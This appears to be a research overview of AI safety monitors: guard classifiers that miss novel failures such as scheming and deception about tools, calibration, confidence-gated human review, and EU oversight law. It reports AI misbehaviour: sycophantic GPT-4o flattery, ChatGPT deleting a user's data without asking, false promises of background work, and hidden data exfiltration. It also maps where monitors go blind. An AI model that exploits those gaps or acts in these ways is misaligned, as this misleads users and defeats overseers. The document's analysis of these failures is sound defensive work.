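A larger guard might generalise better without any novelty signal. Feng and colleagues tested three sizes from each of two model families. The table shows average recall on the seven held-out failures, calculated from their results. The number before the B in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

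| Base model | Guard alone | With perplexity and Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |

In the Qwen family, the smallest guard with both signals did slightly better than a guard about 20 times its size that had neither. But in the Gemma family, the 2B guard with both signals did worse than the 9B guard without them. The signals also barely improved the largest Gemma guard. Feng and colleagues suspect that this model needed different training settings, since they used the same ones for every size.

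Commercial guards are trained on many more kinds of failure than these guards were. To test whether this variety helps, Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard on the original data plus six of the seven held-out kinds of failure, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each kind. Average recall rose from 31.3% to 51.8%, a much larger gain than the novelty signals gave. Recall reached 81.6% on scheming but was still only 1.9% on insecure code.

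Some of that gain comes from overlap among the failures. For example, training on hidden tool calls helps a guard recognise deception about missing tools. To separate the effects of overlap and variety, Feng and colleagues also trained guards with one extra failure each. For each test failure, they counted a conversation as caught if any of the six guards trained on a different failure flagged it. This pooled recall averaged 47.0%, and on most failures it was close to or above the recall of the single guard trained on all six. They conclude that variety helps with some failures but isn't dependable. But the comparison understates the benefit of variety, because each of the six guards wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single guard flags 1%.

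### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Novelty signals can also flag conversations that are unfamiliar but harmless. Feng and colleagues tested this by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%.

They then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that defines "familiar" for the Mahalanobis detector. False alarms fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the unsafe tests stayed at 44.8%. So few examples could have this large an effect if safe English conversations barely vary in the direction that separates them from Swahili. The detector scales distance in each direction by how much the familiar data varies there, and a few distant examples would greatly increase that variation.

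This easily fixes a known source of false alarms, but other languages, dialects and subjects may each need their own fix. The test also doesn't show whether the repaired detector would still catch an unsafe Swahili conversation, because all the Swahili conversations in it were safe.

The Mahalanobis detector responded far more strongly to a change of language than to a change in the assistant's behaviour. It flagged nearly every harmless conversation in a new language, Swahili, but missed more than 90% of the conversations in which an assistant deceived its user about tools.

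### A detector trained only on safe text

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report much better results from a detector built without any harmful examples. Three text-embedding models convert about 40,000 safe prompts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and the detector compares each new prompt with these safe ones. Around each safe prompt, it draws a ball that extends to that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour, then records whether any of these balls contain the new prompt and how many do. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, extending to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch being tested, and records whether any safe prompts fall inside and what share do.

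This gives four numbers for each embedding model, or 12 in all. The detector learns which combinations of these numbers are usual for safe prompts and flags prompts with other combinations, much like Bishop's rule applied to summary numbers. The method is named after the typical set, but it doesn't test whether a prompt's log-probability is close to the average.

Ganguly and colleagues' main claim is that their method cuts false positive rates by a factor of 10 to 40 compared with specialised guards, in an evaluation covering 18 benchmarks. They define the rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures seem to follow the opposite convention. In a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate is 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In a test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the rate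 is 22.17%, or 133 out of 600. The published rates are therefore very likely the share of harmful prompts that the detector missed while wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones. If so, the claimed advantage is fewer misses at a fixed false alarm rate.

The advantage is still large on some tests. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive language from social media, the new method's rate was 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for a guard called DuoGuard. Google's Perspective API was a stronger competitor there, with a rate of 51.7%, and it beat the new method on a collection of news comments, with 14.1% against 17.2%. On BeaverTails and XSTest, two sets of questions for testing language-model safety, the new method did worse than DuoGuard, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73 against about 0.85.

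On a benchmark of toxic prompts in 14 languages, one version of the classifier had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in every language, although Ganguly and colleagues describe its training data as English.

### Why the two studies disagree

In most of these tests, the safe prompts are requests to an assistant, while many of the harmful ones are social media posts, so the two groups differ in style and source as well as in harm. A detector that could only tell requests from posts would score well, just as some image detectors did well by measuring how complicated a picture was. A fairer test would include harmless posts from the same sites.

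The WildGuardMix test lacked this control too, although the collection has its own harmless prompts. Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of the test from their usual assistant requests and counted every adversarial prompt in the collection as harmful, including those labelled harmless.

The method failed when the safe and harmful text came from the same source. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, the dataset that supplied many of MOOD's requests, treating the replies people preferred as safe and the ones they rejected as harmful. Every method they tried performed close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. They attribute this to the data, because the "safe" replies also contain toxic language. The labels are a problem too, since people may reject a reply for being unhelpful. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the method detects harm, but it shows how much the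 method relies on safe and harmful text looking different.

The multilingual results have a similar weakness. Ganguly and colleagues compare harmful prompts in each language with safe prompts from the usual source, and don't report a separate false alarm rate for harmless prompts in those languages. A detector that flagged everything in French would score very well on harmful French prompts. The Swahili test shows that this is a real danger for detectors based on distance.

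Two of the four measures also depend on the other prompts in the test batch. If a batch contains thousands of similar offensive posts, each post's nearest neighbours are very close, so its ball is small and contains no safe prompts. A single offensive post among ordinary requests would have a larger ball, which might well contain safe prompts and make the post look more normal. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two measures, the published rates rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. Typicality tests on images also worked much better on batches than on single pictures.

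A difference in source doesn't fully explain the results, because MOOD's insecure code also came from a different source than its safe conversations, yet the Mahalanobis detector caught only 1.8% of it. One likely reason is that the detector used features from a guard trained to separate safe chats from unsafe ones, a task that hardly requires distinguishing a chat from a program. General text embeddings preserve differences in subject and style. MOOD also allows only 1% false alarms, while the other evaluation appears to allow 5%, and in three of MOOD's tests the requests are familiar and only the reply is new. Running both detectors on MOOD at the same false alarm rate would show how much each of these differences matters.

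### How far to trust a guard's confidence

An overseer could send a reviewer only the conversations on which the safety classifier has low confidence. This works if the classifier's mistakes are among them, but several recent studies found many high-confidence mistakes.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards on seven datasets that they hadn't used to train their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows five of the guards. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

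| Guard | Average F1 | Average calibration error | Calibration error on XSTest replies | Calibration error on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9 | 8.8% | 1.9% | 15.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.2 | 12.6% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 13.8% | 3.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

More accurate guards were not necessarily better calibrated. Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 guards at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but it made substantially more errors at over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard. Calibration also varied greatly between datasets, so a guard that looks well calibrated in one test may be badly overconfident in another.

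Some guards also judged the wrong part of the conversation. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe reply to a safe request and to an unsafe one, and asked each guard to judge only the reply. Replacing the safe request with the unsafe one raised the share of replies flagged as unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but by only 6 for LLaDA-Guard. A guard that relies so heavily on the request could easily miss a new failure that appears only in the reply.

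Wording also affects a guard's ratings. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give the example of a guard that rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 98% safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as 41% safe. They had a language model paraphrase replies and checked whether any paraphrase reversed the guard's verdict. Across six guards, verdicts reversed for less than 1% of the replies first rated as confidently safe, but for 36% to 75% of those first rated as confidently unsafe. The second range is less certain, because figures such as exactly 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few replies were rated as confidently unsafe.

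Even confident "safe" verdicts became less stable when the text was paraphrased in unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Llama Guard 3 8B reversed 6.5% of these verdicts on at least one paraphrase, and Granite Guardian 8B reversed 18.9%.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. Using the average score as the target made the guards more consistent, but partly by pushing them to call everything safe. A more cautious target, which moved towards the lower scores when a few paraphrases looked unusually safe, reduced reversals by about 58% and calibration error by up to 40%. The improvement didn't fully carry over to the new styles, where reversals of confidently safe verdicts rose after training to 10.0% for the Llama guard and 26.9% for the Granite guard.

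A change of format can worsen calibration even more. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on logs of AI agents using tools and on conversations that the guard must judge against a policy supplied with the input. Every public guard they tested had a calibration error above 30% on at least one of three such benchmarks. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an error of 2–9% on familiar formats and 40–49% on the new ones.

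Pham and colleagues retrained this guard on 1,000 cases, presenting each as a prompt, a reply, a conversation, an agent's log and a log of several agents. The training penalised the guard when its confidence on one version of a case exceeded the average probability it gave the correct label on the other versions. Calibration error on the three benchmarks fell to between 6% and 10%. The researchers say the result covers new formats for the kinds of harm in the training data, and they don't claim robustness to new kinds of harm.

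Measured calibration also depends on how researchers turn a guard's output into a verdict. Lek and colleagues report a calibration error of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on the OpenAI moderation dataset, while Pham and colleagues report 4.5% for the same model and dataset. Lek and colleagues ran the model in its "strict" mode, which may explain much of the gap and some of the model's confident errors.

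### Whether guards fail as likelihood models do

Safety classifiers fail more like the pet classifier than like likelihood models, because a safety classifier's score, like a reward, doesn't measure how common a text is. The explanations based on entropy and typical sets therefore don't apply to it.

The Gemma 2 9B guard flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations but only 0.6% of the missing-tool deceptions and none of the insecure code. At that threshold, these failures looked safer than safe conversations did, much as house numbers looked more familiar than photographs. But the same guard caught most controlling replies, so the pattern isn't consistent.

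The likelihood failure probably appears in MOOD's perplexity signal. Adding perplexity didn't raise recall on either kind of tool deception for any of the six base models, and for Gemma 2 9B it cut recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. If dilution were the only problem, these conversations should have had about the same perplexity as ordinary ones, and recall should have changed little. The drop suggests that their perplexity was lower. Tool calls follow a rigid, predictable format, so they may get high likelihoods for the same reason that smooth pictures do.

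LLaDA-Guard uses likelihood in a way that avoids this bias. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can predict them, first given the label "unsafe" and then given the label "safe":

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

As in other likelihood ratios, the subtraction cancels the advantage of text that is easy to predict. With the same trained model, the method's F1 averaged about 4 points higher than when the model predicted the label directly. But the subtraction also removes any sign that the text is unfamiliar. Log-likelihoods of −500 and −510 differ by 10, and so do −5,000 and −5,010 for a text of the same length that fits neither label. In both cases, the guard's confidence that the text is unsafe is 99.995%.

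## What the error rates mean for human review

Nobody can read every conversation or check every action an AI system takes, so developers often use a score to choose what reviewers see. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI agents that prescribe drugs, describes a typical version, in which the agent stops and sends a case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) applies the same idea to agents in general, on the grounds that human review is expensive and may not keep up with the growing number of agents.

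Sending only low-confidence answers to reviewers misses confident mistakes on new kinds of cases. Suppose reviewers see answers below 80% confidence, and a model states the old version of a changed tax rule with 97% confidence. That answer goes straight to the user. Reviewers see only the questions the model is unsure about, most of them familiar, so even careful review won't reveal the tax mistake. Raising the threshold to 98% would catch it, but would probably also send reviewers most of the correct answers.

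DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) work out the best threshold in *Act or Escalate?*. Let p be the agent's chance of being right, c_w the cost of a mistake and c_l the cost of asking a person. Acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, so asking is cheaper when

p < 1 − c_l / c_w

If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the agent should ask whenever p is below 75%. If it costs fifty times as much, the threshold is 98%.

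The formula needs an accurate p. An agent that overstates its chances by 20 points reports 75% when the truth is 55%. If the threshold is 75%, it goes ahead with every case whose true chance is between 55% and 75%, when it should have handed those cases to a person. Moving the threshold easily corrects a constant bias, but the bias may be much larger on a new kind of case than on the cases used to measure it. The formula also assumes that the person who takes over always gets the answer right.

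### A million chats a day

A guard model can also overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, because failures are rare. This invented example uses the rates that Feng and colleagues measured when they tested guards on kinds of failure left out of training. A service handles a million chats a day. A new kind of failure occurs in 100 of them, 20,000 are harmless but unfamiliar, and the other 979,900 are harmless and ordinary. Every monitor flags 1% of the ordinary chats, and it flags the unfamiliar ones at its false alarm rate for harmless chats in Swahili.

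| Monitor | False alarms on unfamiliar chats | All alerts | Failures caught | Alerts per failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0 | about 9,800 | 39 | about 250 |
| Guard with perplexity and Mahalanobis | 19,560 | about 29,400 | 46 | about 640 |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 harmless Swahili examples | 1,520 | about 11,400 | 45 | about 250 |

Adding both novelty signals catches seven more failures but produces about 19,600 more alerts, or 2,800 for each extra failure. At three minutes per alert, the daily workload would rise from 490 hours to 1,470. The monitor with the added examples catches six more failures than the guard alone and produces about 1,500 more alerts. That is about 250 per extra failure, the same rate as the guard alone, so a team that considers the guard worth the review time should probably use this signal too.

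Without the familiar failures in Feng and colleagues' published averages, the three monitors would catch about 31, 39 and 38.

Several assumptions drive these results:

- **False alarms on ordinary chats.** These make up almost all of the guard's alerts. A rate of 0.5% would save about 4,900 alerts a day, but the novelty signals add little at that setting.
- **The number of failures.** With 1,000 new failures instead of 100, the guard would produce only slightly more alerts, and reviewers would find a failure in every 26 or so.
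- **The number of unfamiliar chats.** With 2,000 instead of 20,000, the monitor with both signals would produce about 12,000 alerts instead of 29,400.
- **One kind of unfamiliarity.** If the unfamiliar chats came from 100 different languages and subjects instead of one, the team might need 2,000 checked examples instead of 20.

The mix of failures matters even more. If all 100 were jailbreaks, the guard alone would catch 46 and the guard with both signals would catch 70. If all 100 involved insecure code, the guard alone would catch none and the guard with both signals would catch about one. Picking 1% of chats at random would also catch about one, so for insecure code the guard alone does worse than random selection.

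### Whether reviewers notice what reaches them

The example also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure in the queue. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, gives reason to doubt this. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. So a reviewer's confidence may be as poor a guide to errors as the model's.

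Better displays don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

On some tasks the model is better than the reviewer. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested more than 420 people on 1,886 samples covering factual knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini beat untrained people by about 19 percentage points on average. Handing a case to an untrained person therefore helps only if that person is better than the model on that case.

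Confidence can sometimes pick out those cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that, for checking whether AI-written sentences were true, dividing the work between people and an AI based on the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone. Reviewers did best when given search results and quoted evidence, but they relied on the AI too much when shown its verdict and confidence. This suggests that an alert should include the evidence but leave out the confidence score.

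With 250 alerts for every real failure, reviewers may also stop looking closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the queue with odd but harmless requests. The same work mentions that an automated coding system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 human-reviewed code changes a week, and adds that this number does not measure how thorough the review is.

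*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that a log containing only "accept" or "reject" doesn't distinguish a careful approval from a rubber stamp. One remedy is to mix known failures into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 60%, they would catch about 23 of the 39 failures that the guard flags in the example.

### Agents that decide when to ask

A small 2026 experiment tested whether low confidence picks out the decisions that need review, using 2,004 decisions by two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four benchmarks. Confidence was a meaningful signal on structured question answering but of little use on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Because the experiment included only two models and one software benchmark, the contrast between the domains is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

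*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness on software tasks. Three models attempted 100 harder, multi-step tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent running on the same model then read the proposed fix, explored the code and estimated the chance that the fix worked. In another version, the second agent made its estimate before any work began. AUROC measures how well the estimates separate successful attempts from failed ones.

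| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC before the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The estimates were far too high, but their low AUROCs are the bigger obstacle to using them for review. A team can learn from past results that "73%" means about 35%, and Kaddour and colleagues show that this kind of rescaling nearly eliminates the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex. The team still wouldn't know which fixes to check, because rescaling doesn't change how the fixes are ranked.

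Seeing the finished fix didn't help the models judge it and may have made their judgments worse, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance. On one task, the agent that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main difficulty. The agent that saw the finished fix found it plausible and gave it an 82% chance, but the fix failed. Agents told to check whether fixes were correct gave 72% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success. Telling them to look for bugs instead reduced that share to 45%.

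A second opinion from a different model offers limited protection. When the three models estimated in advance whether an attempt would succeed, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Members of the guard and reward-model ensembles also made the same errors as one another.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran a larger study of when models hand over a decision. They used eight models and records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. In most runs, the prompt also stated how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases. This let the researchers measure how accurate a prediction had to be before each model would act on it.

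The stated accuracy at which a model escalated half its cases varied widely. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and two other models were so cautious that the fitted line put it above 100%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones, so replacing a model with its successor could suddenly change a review team's workload.

When the prompt didn't state a model's accuracy, the model had to rely on its own estimate, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from how often it asked for help. The estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages hid some of the worst errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some online comments.

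After Qwen3.5-9B was trained to read the accuracy stated in the prompt and calculate the expected cost, it made the right choice in almost every test, including tests on film recommendations, which its training had left out. When the prompt gave no accuracy, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Training therefore doesn't solve the problem for a new kind of case, where nobody has measured an accuracy to put in the prompt.

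Agents also often fail to notice that they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that agents passed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. Reinforcement learning improved a 32-billion-parameter model's judgement about whether to ask, and the gains carried over to other domains. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that, across 156 scenarios, every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging a proposed action. A questionnaire about when an agent would ask is therefore likely to make it look more cautious than it is.

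Using a separate model as the monitor still leaves the problem of where to set the threshold for human review. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions from 1 to 10. Some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, were systematically harsher than others, such as Claude Sonnet and Opus. A rule that sends everything rated 7 or above to a person would produce a different review queue for each monitor.

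### Judging a monitor by errors or by novelty

Reviewers have limited time, so it matters what a monitor is supposed to find. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) agrees with Jaeger and colleagues that researchers should score a monitor on the wrong answers it rejects, a task it calls out-of-model-scope detection. One advantage of this task is that it is clearly defined. In one test, moderately brightening CIFAR-10 photographs cut a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. Nobody can say for certain whether the brightened photographs are out-of-distribution, but the labels show which answers are wrong.

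They then simulated a *perfect* novelty detector, using the known source of each picture, to see how safe it would be. They tested it with two network designs on 27 collections of unfamiliar pictures, which included new categories, changes such as blur, and adversarial images. Even with new categories, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the detector let through the classifier's errors on familiar pictures. It did worse on the other two types, where it also rejected many pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

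The 93% probably overstates the value of novelty detection, because it depends on how many new pictures are in the test. Suppose a classifier gets 6.3% of familiar pictures and all new ones wrong. On 10,000 familiar pictures and 10,000 new ones, it makes 10,630 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of them. With only 100 new pictures, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. New cases are likely to be the minority in most deployed systems.

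Guérin and colleagues also found that the choice of criterion changed how detectors compared. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to set monitors' thresholds, uses their error-based approach.

The main objection to scoring monitors by errors is that some new cases matter before anyone can see an error. This scoring requires knowing the right answers, which is easy for labelled photographs and hard for an agent whose mistake may come to light weeks later. Some errors also do more harm than others. Feng and colleagues argue that the extra false alarms from novelty detection may be worth accepting to catch catastrophic failures. Guérin and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because a model gets every input from a new category wrong. Scoring by errors seems right for comparing monitors on failures that people can label, but it can't show how well a monitor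 will do on failures that nobody has thought to label. Testing on held-out kinds of failure is the nearest substitute.

### Learning from users' reactions

Developers can also look for new failures after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and group similar cases into themes. Developers don't have to specify in advance which failures to look for.

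One user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking for clarification or making a backup. The problem became visible only when the user ran the code and complained about the lost data. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on something in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

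Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. This is a modest improvement on choosing conversations at random. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, only about 2% of these would. The method therefore depends heavily on its second step, in which a model identifies what happened. Newer models did this better than older ones when tested against labels from human experts. The method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

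The method relies on users reacting badly. It sometimes found problems that users seemed not to notice, but a failure that people enjoy may not worsen their mood. When an agent works alone overnight, there are no user reactions for the method to use.

OpenAI had already released a model with a failure of this kind. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations generally looked good and that people seemed to like the new model in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI decided to trust the positive results. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it.

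The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, so the episode may be a real case of reward over-optimisation. Because user approval was part of both the training and the test, the test could hardly reveal excessive approval-seeking.

Recovery was fast by comparison. After monitoring early use for two days, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a great many people to the model. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, give testers' impressions more weight, and let volunteers try some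 models early.

### Audits, reports and limits on actions

Some safeguards work without any measure of confidence or novelty.

| Safeguard | How it deals with a new failure | What it tends to miss | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A reviewer comes across one by chance | Rare failures, and those reviewers can't recognise | Usually after the harm |
| User reports and reactions | The failure upsets someone | Failures that please users or stay hidden | After the harm |
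| Limits on permitted actions | The system can't take the action without approval | Harmful words, and misuse of permitted actions | Before the harm |

A random audit selects chats without using any score, so its selection has no systematic blind spot, but it finds rare failures slowly. If one chat in 10,000 contains a new failure, reviewers must read about 30,000 random chats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 1,000 a day, that takes a month, during which the service in the earlier example would have produced 3,000 such failures. Audits are mainly useful for estimating how much the other monitors miss, which reviewers cannot do by studying those monitors' alerts. Reviewers also don't have to guess what a new failure will look like, as long as they can recognise one.

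User reports take little effort to collect and cover all the traffic, but the people who send them aren't a random sample. Customers will complain about a lost spreadsheet, but they may never find out that their assistant secretly emailed their data to a stranger. Feng and colleagues' guards rarely caught such hidden actions either.

Limiting an agent's actions would stop many of these mistakes. If an agent needs approval to email a new address, the safeguard doesn't depend on whether a monitor flags the conversation as unusual or how confident the agent is. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 50 permanently delete something. Having a person review all 50 takes little time and covers mistakes the agent is confident about as well as those it is unsure about. Requiring deletion code to make a backup first would also have reduced the damage from the Excel macro. But someone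 has to list the dangerous actions in advance, the reviewer can still be careless, and no such list would have prevented GPT-4o's flattery.

These safeguards fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to combine them. A review team could reasonably put approval of irreversible actions first, reserve a fixed share of its time for random audits, and divide the rest between cases flagged by confidence scores and those flagged by novelty scores, according to how many failures reviewers find in each group.

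### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes certain uses in hiring and credit scoring but not every chatbot. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

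- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

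These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

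Article 14 doesn't mention confidence thresholds, set a maximum error rate or require a person to check every decision. A provider could therefore include confidence-based review among its measures. But overseers who see only low-confidence cases probably couldn't detect the anomalies that a system handles with confidence. Random audits and records of the system's overall behaviour would better fit the article's wording on detecting anomalies.

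It is also unclear how a regulator would test whether oversight is effective, a problem that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for focusing on how providers make people aware of the bias and paying too little attention to the design and working conditions that cause it. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) cites Green's earlier finding that oversight policies often assume, without evidence, that reviewers have the abilities they need. Mixing known failures into reviewers' queues and publishing the share they catch would provide some of that evidence, at least for failures that someone has already thought of.
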